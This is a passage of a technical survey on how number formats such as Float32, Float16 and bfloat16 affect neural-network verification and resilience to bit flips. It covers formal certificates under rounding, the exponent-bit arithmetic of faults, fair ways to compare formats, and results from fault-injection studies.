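| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The last column comes from running a 64-bit copy of the network alongside the Float32 one. The result is still a guarantee, although the measured difference between the two networks replaces part of the worst-case allowance and the measured size of the activations reduces much of the rest.

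The tool certified nothing in Float16, with or without measurements. ERAN, an established verifier that can also account for rounding, certified nothing in Float16 on the five image networks either. Even in Float32, ERAN lost most of its certificates on three of the five networks, under settings that favoured it. On EMNIST-Balanced, the share of images that were correctly classified and certified fell from 54.5% to 0.7%.

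The CIFAR-10 result suggests that losses would be greater with larger images, such as frames from a driving camera, which contain far more values. The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers but lost only about one percentage point, mainly because its inputs differ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its vector is nearly three times as long as an EMNIST-ByClass one, and the rounding allowance grows with that length. The required distance for CIFAR-10 is also less than half as large, so rounding makes up a greater share of what the check subtracts.

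After a setup calculation of 5 seconds to about 3 minutes per network, the tool needs only 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Its error bound holds for any order of additions, which addresses much of the objection from Szász and colleagues, but it has to allow for the worst order.

The guarantee applies only to software that rounds as the theory assumes. Murray had to avoid the machine-learning library TensorFlow because it replaces subnormal numbers with zero in Float32. An extension of the theory covers that behaviour, but not yet fused operations or special GPU modes, such as PyTorch's reduced-precision default for convolutions. The tool handles only plain networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so it could not certify a typical vision network even in Float32. A computer has checked the proofs of the theory, but not the Python program that applies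 it.

### Verifying the program itself

A more direct way to address the gap is to verify the code that will run. Software verifiers take a program and a condition, and try to prove that no input can violate it. They can model each Float32 operation bit by bit, so a correct proof covers the actual program, including the order in which it adds numbers.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program in advance and gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for the rest.

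Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but in ten cases a tool reported an unsafe program as safe. CBMC gave the most correct answers, solving 371 programs, but it also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 with no errors, but it solved only 16 in one group of 108 small networks. The tools did best on individual layers, with an average success rate of 42%, compared with 3% on 296 programs containing networks trained for control tasks, such as docking a spacecraft.

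Newer versions do not always solve more programs. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, while its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools are not ready to verify neural networks. All the network code in their tests used 32-bit numbers, so the results give no direct evidence about Float16.

Networks with very few inputs allow a simpler method. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding the inputs to a limited set of values and running the deployed program on every combination. The result is exact and requires no analysis of rounding error, so the method works for any number format, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input.

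Checking every combination of input values is practical only for networks with very few inputs. Two unrestricted Float16 inputs have about 4.3 billion combinations, which a program could check in 72 minutes at a million per second. Three inputs would take about nine years. Rounding the inputs more coarsely makes a few more feasible, but a camera image has far too many.

### Proving that the vehicle stays safe

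A driver cares more about avoiding a collision than about whether each decision stays the same. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) proves safety for the whole control loop over unlimited time, allowing for errors in sensing, calculation and movement.

One of their examples is a robot driving towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is p, and it chooses a speed v for the next control cycle, which lasts up to T seconds. If it can only move forwards, any speed with p − Tv ≥ 0 is safe in exact arithmetic. But once the robot reaches the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and the slightest positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier only postpones the problem. If the robot can also reverse, it can choose a speed that satisfies

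p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

and remain safe despite any speed error up to δ. The team then proves that the network always chooses such a speed, and uses a tool called Daisy to generate code whose rounding error stays below δ.

They applied the method to adaptive cruise control and to a system that helps aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending. One set of cruise-control rules, which earlier work had proved safe in exact arithmetic, did not tolerate errors in the network's output, so the team had to change the rules. Proofs that assume exact arithmetic can therefore fail for the behaviour of a whole vehicle as well as for a single decision.

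The method requires a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion and a set of control rules already proved safe, which is hard to meet in city traffic. Daisy works best on simple code without loops or arrays, so it suits small controllers better than vision networks. It generates fixed-point code, which stores numbers as integers with an implied binary point, rather than Float16 code. The safety proof needs only a guaranteed limit on the error, so the same argument could apply to a Float16 controller if someone proved such a limit for it. Murray's method could not prove a useful limit for larger networks.

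### What carries over from a Float32 proof

Adapting a Float32 proof to the converted network may save work. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents a method for this called FANC. A verifier normally follows a set of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, and checks that every possible output gives the right class. FANC saves regions of intermediate values that the original network's remaining layers always classify correctly.

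For the converted network, FANC first adjusts these regions slightly and checks that the network's remaining layers still give the right class for everything inside them. It then follows each new set of inputs to the saved layer. If the set fits inside a saved region, the proof is complete. Otherwise, FANC continues through the remaining layers as usual. The converted network therefore still gets its own proof, and the saved regions are only a guide to where a proof is likely to succeed.

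This made verification 1.28 to 4.13 times as fast on Float16 versions of four networks with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons, not counting the time to create the regions. In the best case, the average time fell from 38 seconds to 9. The method helps with changes such as rotation, brightness or a small altered patch, but not when every pixel can change slightly.

In these experiments, "Float16" means only that the weights were stored in 16 bits, so the new proof accounts for the rounded weights but not for Float16 arithmetic. DeepZ, the underlying verifier, was also one of the verifiers that missed Szász and colleagues' network whose behaviour depends on precision.

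Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that reusing regions saved from earlier proofs can slow verification if the verifier does it indiscriminately. Their tool places the regions automatically and skips them when they are unlikely to help, which made it 1.3 times as fast on average as an earlier reuse method.

Statistical certificates also need renewing when a network is converted to lower precision. In randomized smoothing, the network classifies many noisy copies of an input, and the certificate depends on how strongly one class wins the vote. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* notes that this guarantee may not hold for the converted network. Its method reuses results from the original network to certify the new one with far fewer samples, up to 4.1 times as fast as starting from scratch.

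## What one flipped bit does, and how to compare the two formats fairly

The comparisons and proofs so far assume that the hardware works correctly. When a fault flips a stored bit, the damage depends on which bit it is and which number it belongs to, and can mostly be worked out with simple arithmetic. Comparing two formats of different lengths is harder, because Float16 can look twice as vulnerable as Float32 or no more vulnerable, depending on what the test holds equal.

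### Flipping each exponent bit of 0.05

A weight of 0.05 is 1.6 × 2^−5. Its exponent field therefore holds 127 − 5 = 122 in Float32, which is 01111010 in binary, and 15 − 5 = 10 in Float16, which is 01010. Each exponent bit has a place value of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A flip from 0 to 1 adds the place value to the exponent, and a flip from 1 to 0 subtracts it. If the bit's place value is v, the flip changes a number x to

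x × 2^v if the bit was 0, or x / 2^v if it was 1

Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller, in *Model Driven Analysis of Faulty IEEE-754 Scalars*, derived this rule for the standard binary formats. For 0.05 it gives:

| Place value of the flipped bit | Result in Float32 | Result in Float16 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.7 × 10^37 (× 2^128) | no such bit |
| 64 | 2.7 × 10^−21 | no such bit |
| 32 | 1.2 × 10^−11 | no such bit |
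| 16 | 0.00000076 | about 3,277 (× 65,536) |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.8 (× 16) | 0.8 (× 16) |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1 (× 2) | 0.1 (× 2) |

The last four rows agree because the two biases, 127 and 15, differ by 112, which is a multiple of 16. Any number that is normal in both formats therefore has the same last four exponent bits in both. *UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) reports this pattern in trained weights converted between four floating-point formats.

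Float32's extra exponent bits, with place values 64, 32 and 16, are all ones for any weight between about 0.00003 and 2. Flipping one of them shrinks the weight almost to zero, and the network can usually tolerate losing one small weight. In weights below this range, some of these bits are zeros, and flipping a zero to a one makes the weight larger. The result is still below 2 because the top exponent bit is still zero.

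So in either format, a weight below 2 has only one bit that can turn it into a number of 2 or more. *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* (2013) made much the same point about 64-bit numbers in scientific computing, where scaling the data to small values leaves one dangerous exponent bit per number.

### Weights of zero and one

The multiplication rule does not hold for the special exponent codes. A weight of at least 1 but less than 2 has an exponent of 0, stored as 01111111 in Float32 and 01111 in Float16. Flipping the top bit makes the field all ones, which turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity and any other weight in this range into NaN. Few ordinary weights are this large, but the scale factors in normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range, often start training at exactly 1.

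Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of zero into 2 in both formats. The exponent field changes from 0 to 16 in Float16 and from 0 to 128 in Float32, and both values represent 2^1. Pruned networks, which have had connections removed, can contain millions of zero weights, so the worst flip in one of their weights is often much milder. In Float16, the flip is also mild for nonzero weights smaller than 0.000061 in magnitude, which the format stores as subnormal numbers. A weight of 0.00001 becomes about 2.3 in Float16 but 3.4 × 10^33 in Float32.

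### Sign bits, fraction bits and bfloat16

Flipping the sign of 0.05 gives −0.05, an error of twice the weight. Flipping the first fraction bit changes 1.6 × 2^−5 to 1.1 × 2^−5, or 0.034. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, give the general formula for fraction bit k, counting from the left:

error = |x| × 2^−k / (1 + fraction)

Flipping one fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size, which happens when the fraction is zero and the first bit flips. Flipping all the fraction bits changes the number by less than its own size. The last fraction bit of 0.05 is worth 0.00003 in Float16 and 0.000000004 in Float32, far too little to matter in most networks. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the lowest fraction bits could be left unprotected in 16 networks. In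 the most sensitive network for each format, 6 of 10 could be left unprotected in Float16, 15 of 23 in Float32 and 4 of 7 in bfloat16.

bfloat16 has the same exponent field as Float32, so flipping its top exponent bit also turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10^37. But it packs that field into half as many bits. A random flip in a bfloat16 number hits the top exponent bit once in 16 times, compared with once in 32 for Float32. This may explain a ranking in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), in which language models recovered best from flips in Float16, then Float32, then bfloat16. The wider exponent explains why bfloat16 did worse than Float16, but not why it did worse than Float32.

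### Numbers of 2 and above

Activations are often larger than weights, and once a value reaches 2, its top exponent bit is already one, so flipping that bit shrinks the number. The exponent bits below it are mostly zeros, and flipping one of those zeros makes the number larger.

An activation of 10 has the exponent field 10000010 in Float32. Flipping the second bit of that field multiplies the activation by 2^64, and flipping the third, fourth or fifth multiplies it by about 4.3 billion, 65,536 or 256. In Float16 the field is 10010, and the worst flip multiplies the activation by 256, giving 2,560. Float32 therefore has three bits that, when flipped, increase this activation more than any single flip in Float16. A conclusion about weights may not apply to activations, even in the same network.

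The effect of a flip depends on the stored value, even within one layer and one bit position. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped a single exponent bit in a range of activations in a small image classifier. The flip had little or no effect on accuracy for some ranges of values but caused a sharp drop for others.

### When a larger error makes no difference

Suppose a neuron's correct total is about 1 and the input to our 0.05 weight is 0.5, so the weight contributes 0.025. After a flip in the top exponent bit, it contributes about 1,638 in Float16 and 8.5 × 10^36 in Float32. Both are far larger than the rest of the neuron's total. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. If the error is negative, ReLU only sets the neuron's output to zero, but a positive error passes to the next layer at full size.

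The flip causes a much larger error in Float32, but it is no more likely to make this multiplication overflow. It multiplies a Float16 weight by 2^16, and the largest Float16 value is also about 2^16. For Float32, the multiplier and the largest value are both about 2^128. In either format, the product overflows if the correct product would have been about 1 or more. But if a network stores its weights in Float16 and does its arithmetic in Float32, the corrupted product stays finite, so a check for infinities would miss it.

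Beyond some point, then, a larger error does not necessarily do more harm. Haripriya and Tudu, in *Fault Robustness of Custom Floating-Point and Integer Formats*, found that exponent faults caused similar worst-case accuracy losses in Float16 (34.6%) and bfloat16 (36.2%), although bfloat16's errors can be much larger. A 16-bit format with only four exponent bits lost 6.1%. Flipping that format's top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by only 256, which would turn 0.05 into 12.8.

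### The expected squared error

A team may want one figure that covers every possible flip. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) derives one, the expected squared error of a neuron's output when each bit of its stored weights flips independently with probability p.

The correct output is y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ are the weights and xᵢ the inputs, and y′ is the output with corrupted weights. Let Γᵢ be the average value of the corrupted weight over all possible flips, and Ωᵢ the average of its square. The mean squared error of any estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Because the weights change independently, their variances add up, which gives:

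E[(y′ − y)²] = Σ xᵢ²(Ωᵢ − Γᵢ²) + (Σ xᵢ(Γᵢ − wᵢ))²

The remaining task is to find Γ and Ω for one weight. The bits flip independently, so the average of the corrupted weight is the product of the averages of its sign, its fraction part and its power of two. The sign has a square of 1 whether it flips or not. The variance of the fraction part is p(1 − p)(1/4 + 1/16 + …), which is always less than p/3. The exponent part has no such small limit. If the original exponent is e, the average square of the corrupted power of two is

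2^(2e) × the product, over all exponent bits, of [(1 − p) + p × 2^(±2v)]

where v is again the bit's place value, with a plus sign if the bit is 0 and a minus sign if it is 1. For a weight below 2, the top exponent bit contributes a term of p × 2^256 in Float32 and p × 2^32 in Float16. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the expected squared error grows in proportion to 2^(2^E), where E is the number of exponent bits.

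When p is small, two flips in one weight are so rare that a simpler version is enough:

expected squared error of one weight ≈ p × the sum of the squared errors from each single flip

Suppose we flip each bit of 0.05 separately and add up the squared changes in value. In Float16, the top exponent bit contributes about 10.7 million to the sum, and the other 15 bits together contribute about 0.58. In Float32, the top exponent bit contributes 2.9 × 10^74.

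Now take a neuron with 256 weights of 0.05, all with an input of 1, so that the correct output is 12.8. In Float16, at a bit error rate of 10^−8, no top exponent bit has flipped more than 99.999% of the time, and the output is almost exactly right. About once in 390,000 times, one has flipped and the output is wrong by about 3,277. The expected squared error is about 27, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 5, far from the actual error in either case.

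In Float32 the same calculation gives about 7 × 10^68, although large errors are no more frequent than in Float16. The expected squared error therefore ranks the formats by the size of the error in a bad output, but a safety engineer needs to know how often the decision is wrong.

In Bacellar and colleagues' experiments, Float32 and Float16 networks both fell to the level of random guessing at a bit error rate of around 10^−5, despite the enormous gap in expected error between the formats. A simpler explanation is that both formats have about the same number of damaging flips. Their basic network for 28 × 28-pixel images has about 203,000 weights, each with one top exponent bit, so about two of those bits flip at that rate in either format.

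### What the derivation leaves out

The formula covers only faults in stored weights and assumes correct inputs and fault-free arithmetic. It leaves out infinities and NaNs because they have no finite average. It therefore excludes one of the most harmful faults for a network, which is a flip of the top exponent bit in a weight that is at least 1 and less than 2.

The assumption of independent flips is more questionable. Bacellar and colleagues call it a first approximation, best suited to isolated memory errors, and note that faults affecting several bits together could cause more damage than the formula predicts. *Resilience in Numerical Methods* (2014) objected that nobody knew whether real hardware faults looked like random bit flips. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which studies faults during language model training, avoids the assumption by simulating faults in the circuits and injecting the resulting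 patterns of wrong values.

Ko and colleagues describe one way flips can cluster. In HBM3, a type of memory used on data-centre GPUs, a single faulty driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits in one access. If those bits are adjacent, they could hold one Float32 weight or two Float16 weights, so the fault could hit one top exponent bit in Float32 or two in Float16. A Float16 network takes up half as much memory and would suffer such faults half as often, but each fault could corrupt twice as many weights.

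Deliberate attacks may follow another pattern. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports that corrupting stored networks with electromagnetic pulses turned about 1.27% of Float32 weights into NaN, compared with about 0.10% of Float16 weights. It attributes the difference to Float16's shorter exponent. But random bits would produce more NaNs in Float16, because its five exponent bits are more likely to all be ones than Float32's eight, so the result probably depends on which bytes the pulses changed.

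### Three fair comparisons with different answers

The driver-assistance system openpilot uses a neural network called Supercombo to turn camera images into a driving plan. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested a version with 5,811,616 weights, which take up 185,971,712 bits in Float32. The same weights would take up half as many bits in Float16, but each would still have one top exponent bit.

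| What the test holds equal | Expected flips, Float32 | Expected flips, Float16 | Expected top-exponent flips, Float32 | Expected top-exponent flips, Float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit error rate of 10^−8 | 1.86 | 0.93 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Exactly two flips | 2 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 operating hours, at 1,000 FIT per million bits | 0.186 | 0.093 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |

At an equal bit error rate, Float32 has twice as many flips, but the extra ones fall on bits that Float16 does not have. These are 13 low fraction bits and three exponent bits, which for most weights shrink the value when flipped. The number of top-exponent flips is the same, and each one is less extreme in Float16. On this arithmetic, Float16 weights should be at least as robust as Float32 weights. This comparison is useful to a designer choosing a format for memory with a given error rate, perhaps caused by a lower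 supply voltage.

With an equal number of flips, Float16 looks worse. The chance that at least one of two random flips hits a top exponent bit is

1 − (31/32)² = 6.2% in Float32, and 1 − (15/16)² = 12.1% in Float16

This comparison shows how likely harm is once a known number of faults has hit the network. It is useful for testing a recovery mechanism, or for studying an attack in which someone can flip a fixed number of random bits. It cannot show which format is safer in service, because it does not account for a network stored in fewer bits being hit less often.

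Some studies compare formats this way without making it obvious. Hassan and Rehman define the bit error rate as the number of flips divided by the number of bits, but inject as many flips into their 16-bit format as into the 32-bit original, "to ensure a fair comparison". The true bit error rate in the 16-bit network is therefore twice the stated one. This makes the test harder for the format they propose, so it does not undermine their case, but a reader who took the rates literally would underestimate how well 16-bit storage did.

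In some of their tests, Mubarik and colleagues flip one random bit in a given share of the values. At the same fault rate per number, a Float16 network again gets twice as many flips in the top exponent bit as a Float32 network with the same number of values.

For a product in service, the most important comparison is over equal operating hours. Mubarik and colleagues assume 1,000 FIT per million bits of unprotected SRAM, the fast memory on a chip. Eight megabytes would have a rate of 64,000 FIT, or one flip every 1.8 years. At the same rate per bit, the openpilot weights would have a flip about every 5,400 hours in Float32 and every 10,800 hours in Float16. In both formats, a flip would hit a top exponent bit about every 172,000 hours. A million cars, each driven two hours a day, would together have about 4,200 such flips a year. These figures are illustrative, since large networks usually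 keep their weights in DRAM, which has a different error rate, and ECC would correct most single flips.

In this example, comparing the formats over equal hours gives the same answer as comparing them at an equal bit error rate, because the memory and the number of weights stay the same. A real conversion may change them. If the team uses the saved memory for a network with twice as many weights, the Float16 version has as many bits as the old Float32 one and twice as many top exponent bits. The Float16 version may also run on different circuits or process more frames per hour. Faults in arithmetic units depend on the size of those units and how long they are busy, so they can't be predicted from the number of stored bits.

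The yardsticks are connected by a simple relation:

harmful faults per hour = flips per hour × chance that a flip is harmful

A test that injects the same number of flips into each format measures only the last factor, the risk per flip. If Float16 doubles that factor but halves the number of flips per hour, the overall risk is the same.

### How many injections are enough

Even a small network has too many possible faults to test them all in a driving simulator. Besides the 186 million single-bit faults, Schmedding and colleagues list 5.8 billion ways to flip two bits of one openpilot weight, although their figure counts each pair twice. The usual solution is to inject faults at random and estimate the failure rate from the sample. If the true rate is r and the sample has n independent injections, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

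1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

For 1,000 injections, the margin is at most 3.1 percentage points, which it reaches when r is 50%. Researchers often quote this maximum as "95% confidence, ±3%" for campaigns of 1,000 faults, as Schmedding and colleagues do. At a failure rate of 2%, the margin is about 0.9 points, almost half of the rate.

The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n injections is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30 in which no patient had a particular side effect. So the failure rate could still be about 0.3% after 1,000 injections with no failures. For the openpilot weights in Float32, that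 could mean about 558,000 harmful bits.

Most random flips also land on harmless bits. Of 1,000 random flips in Float32 weights, only about 31 hit a top exponent bit. If none of those 31 caused a failure, the true failure rate for top-exponent flips could still be as high as about 9%. If all 1,000 flips were in top exponent bits and none caused a failure, that limit would fall to 0.3%. The team would then have to weight this result by 1/32 when calculating the overall failure rate, because only one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit. Schmedding and colleagues consider 1,000 random injections unlikely to find rare dangerous cases and search for harmful weights directly, but a failure rate from such a search does not estimate how often random faults cause harm.

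Bires and colleagues offer a more systematic way to concentrate the effort. They want a separate failure rate for each layer and bit position, within one percentage point at 99% confidence. Without any prior knowledge, this can take about 16,600 injections for a single layer and bit. Their method first sorts the values in a layer into ranges in which flipping that bit has a similar numerical effect. The number of injections in each range is proportional to

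W × √(r(1 − r))

W is the share of the layer's values in the range, and r is now a risk score from 0 to 1, based on how much the flip changes the value. The method injects the most faults into common ranges where the outcome is uncertain. It then averages the measured failure rates, weighting each range by W.

For activations in ResNet8, a small image classifier, this method took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier statistical method. Bires and colleagues also ran all 9.4 million injections in their reference campaign, and the estimates stayed within the one-point target. However, ranges with a score close to 0 or 1 get few injections, so a wrong score could hide a real problem. When the team made the scores more extreme, most settings missed the target. The tests used only Float32, and a one-point margin is too wide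 to measure failures that happen once in 1,000 faults.

Comparing two formats takes more injections than measuring one. Suppose 2% of faults cause a critical error in Float32 and 3% do in Float16. With 1,000 injections in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss it. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 3,800 injections in each format. Running each of 1,000 corrupted networks on 100 images still gives only 1,000 independent faults, because all 100 results from a network depend on the same flipped bit. It is a better use of the same computing time to flip the corresponding bit of the same weight in both versions, run them on the same inputs and count the cases in which only one version fails.

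## What fault injection into weights and computations has found

Researchers can calculate how much a flipped bit changes a number, but to measure how often it changes a network's answer, they inject faults while the network runs. Several studies from 2026 did this in more than one number format. Their percentages are hard to combine because one study flips a single bit while another corrupts millions, and few of them test Float32 and Float16 side by side.

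### Four ways to use 16 bits

Haripriya and Tudu tested fourteen low-precision formats, including several with 16 bits. They simulated memory faults that flip several random bits at once in three compact image classifiers (MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18), using three standard small-image datasets. Sensitivity to these faults depended mainly on the width of the exponent field, so you can't predict how a network will respond to them just from knowing that its format has 16 bits.

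The table shows how the worst single bit flip changes our weight of 0.05 in four 16-bit formats, along with the measured losses. E4M11 has 4 exponent bits and 11 fraction bits. For the integer row, we assume that the largest integer stands for 1.

| Format | Exponent bits | 0.05 after the worst flip | Average worst-case accuracy loss from exponent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1.7 × 10^37 | 36.2% |
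| Float16 | 5 | 3,277 | 34.6% |
| E4M11 | 4 | 12.8 | 6.1% |
| 16-bit integer | 0 | −0.95 | no exponent to corrupt |

The loss falls sharply only at E4M11, which fits the earlier point that once an error is far larger than the other terms in a neuron's sum, making it larger has no further effect.

Without faults, E4M11 networks scored on average 0.23% below Float32, about the same as Float16 and bfloat16. The 16-bit integers had about 12 times the rounding noise power of E4M11, and 8-bit integers lost more accuracy on the harder tasks. Haripriya and Tudu therefore recommend E4M11 and say that the choice of format can improve reliability without adding overhead.

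That holds only if the processor supports the format and the network fits its range. Under the usual conventions, the largest E4M11 value is just under 256. The largest activations in the five weather models described earlier ranged from about 120 to 1,700, so some of them would overflow unless the software rescaled them.

### One electromagnetic pulse, four formats

*The Weight of a Bit* reports on physical faults. The team wrote part of a network's weights to a 4-megabyte memory chip without error correction, fired one electromagnetic pulse at the chip and read the weights back. They then ran the damaged network on a GPU that had not been exposed to the pulse. They repeated this for ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 in four formats and tested each of the 352 damaged networks on 4,096 ImageNet photographs.

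The pulse changed about 6% of the bits in Float32, Float16 and 4-bit integers, and 7.5% in 8-bit integers, so the formats had nearly the same bit error rate. At that rate, a full chip would have about two million wrong bits, whereas a cosmic ray typically flips one or a few.

All three ResNets fell close to random guessing, which is 0.1%, in both floating-point formats, wherever in the network the damage was. The results for VGG-11 and for ResNet-50's integer versions were more varied:

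| Network and format | Accuracy without faults | Damage in early layers | Damage in middle layers | Damage in final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, Float32 | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, Float16 | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
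| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.68% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |

After the pulse, a smaller share of weights were NaNs in Float16 than in Float32 (0.10% against 1.27%), and the range of the weights had widened less (by a factor of about 10^6 against 10^39). But a full chip holds about two million Float16 weights or one million Float32 weights, so there were still roughly 2,100 NaNs in Float16, compared with 13,000 in Float32. Both counts are about equally destructive, because a single NaN turns every sum it enters into NaN.

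The exception is the last piece of VGG-11, which filled only 1.4 megabytes of the chip in Float16. The network kept most of its accuracy when the pulse hit this piece. Damage to the last piece of the Float32 version, which contains the same weights, reduced accuracy to 0.12%. This is the only clear advantage for Float16 in the accuracy results.

Integer formats did much better than floating-point formats, but not in every layer. The middle pieces of VGG-11 belong to a single layer that takes up about 98 megabytes in 8-bit form, and one pulse altered only about 0.6% of its weights. The network can tolerate that if every wrong weight stays within the normal range. In the floating-point versions, one pulse reached an even smaller share of the same layer and still destroyed the output. Early layers are small enough for one pulse to cover completely, and when it did, the network failed in every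 format.

These results apply more to a physical attack or a gross memory failure than to cosmic rays, because the pulse overwrote whole rows of bytes with the same value, and the same addresses failed again after power cycles and on different days.

### Sensitive bits in computed values

A fault can also corrupt an intermediate result, which tends to be larger than a weight and exists only briefly. Mubarik and colleagues corrupted such results in 16 networks, and their data allow a direct comparison of all three formats. They targeted the outputs of convolution blocks in the convolutional networks. In networks with attention, they mainly targeted the scores that set how strongly parts of the input influence each other.

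Their main test chose one bit position and flipped it in every value of the targeted data at once. Starting from the lowest bit, they recorded how many positions the network could tolerate. For image classifiers, this meant losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy. Subtracting that number from the length of the format gives the bits that still need protection:

| Network | Float32 | Float16 | bfloat16 |
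|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 8 of 32 | 5 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| MobileNetV3 (images) | 9 of 32 | 6 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 8 of 32 | 5 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Llama-3 8B (text) | 9 of 32 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generation) | 14 of 32 | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

In ResNet-50, the sensitive bits are the sign bit and every exponent bit except the lowest. Float16 has five of these per value, while Float32 and bfloat16 have eight because their exponents are longer. At an equal bit error rate, Float16 values therefore have the fewest sensitive flips. If exactly one random bit flips, the chance that it is sensitive is 5 in 16 for Float16, 8 in 32 for Float32 and 8 in 16 for bfloat16.

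This test is severe because no natural fault flips the same bit in every value. A bit that fails it may be harmless when it flips in a single value. When the team flipped random bits instead, all 16 networks stayed within 1% of their normal quality with up to one wrong value in 10,000. Quality collapsed at around one in 1,000.

In weights below 2, only a flip of the top exponent bit can do great damage, but in computed values, flips of lower exponent bits can too. In the Float16 version of Llama-3, flipping the exponent bit with a place value of 4, two positions below the top, in 1% of the attention scores raised perplexity from 6.64 to 98.6. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Flipping the next lower bit instead raised it only to 7.01.

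### bfloat16 against Float16 in matrix units

Research from 2017 on accelerator chips, cited by Mubarik and colleagues, had already found that how an error spreads depends strongly on the number format, the range of values, how often the chip reuses data and the type of layer.

In *MPGemmFI*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied faults in GPU matrix units, which multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in Float32. On an NVIDIA GPU, they picked one product at random, flipped one, two or four of its bits and added the wrong value to the total. They compared Float16, bfloat16 and TF32 (the reduced-precision mode that PyTorch uses by default for "Float32" convolutions), but did not test full Float32.

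Flipping four bits in bfloat16 networks lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 93.0% to 85.9% and that of BERT, a language network, from 81.6% to 78.6%. Float16 and TF32 networks lost about one percentage point on average. Fang and colleagues found bfloat16 to be 3.97 times less resilient than Float16 and 3.11 times less resilient than TF32 across the five networks they tested.

A single flip changed the total in 76% of the Float16 trials on ResNet-18 and 40% of the bfloat16 trials. Errors were also more frequent in Float16 than in bfloat16 in three of the other four networks, and equally frequent in BERT.

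The likely reason is that many products in these networks are zero. Flipping the first fraction bit of a zero gives 0.00003 in Float16, which can be large enough to change a Float32 total. In bfloat16 it gives about 6 × 10^−39, which is lost when the unit adds it to almost any other number. So Float16 had more errors than bfloat16, but most were small, whereas some of the bfloat16 errors were gigantic. Float16 would therefore rank as the weaker format in a study that counts changed numbers, but as the stronger in one that counts wrong answers.

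The factor of 3.97 is unsuitable for safety calculations. It is an average of ratios between mostly small losses, and faults hardly affected one of the five networks, which plays a video game, in any format. Fang and colleagues also trained a separate network for each format, so some of the difference may come from what the networks learned.

### Language models with one flipped bit

*Not All Errors Are Equal* tests three language models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 sets of questions and tasks. In each trial, the team flipped one bit in either a weight or an intermediate result. Most trials used Float16 networks.

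Flips in the top exponent bit again caused most of the harm. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered 84.0% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without faults. Flipping the top exponent bit of an intermediate result lowered this to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. The paper ranks Float16 ahead of Float32 and bfloat16, as mentioned earlier, but gives no figures to show how large the gaps are.

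Weight faults did more damage than computation faults when the model had to write a long answer. On programming tasks, the three models solved an average of 42.4% without faults, 40.2% after a bit flip in an intermediate result while they were reading the question, and 38.2% after a bit flip in a weight at the same stage. The wrong intermediate result affects only one pass through the network, but the wrong weight is used to produce every later word.

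The location of the fault also mattered. In Phi, accuracy on science questions was 81% to 82% after a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and slightly above 80% after a fault in the last three. Later blocks can dampen an error from an earlier one, but few or none remain to dampen an error in the last three. Within a block, layers that compress many values into fewer were the most fragile, and layers that expand them were the most robust.

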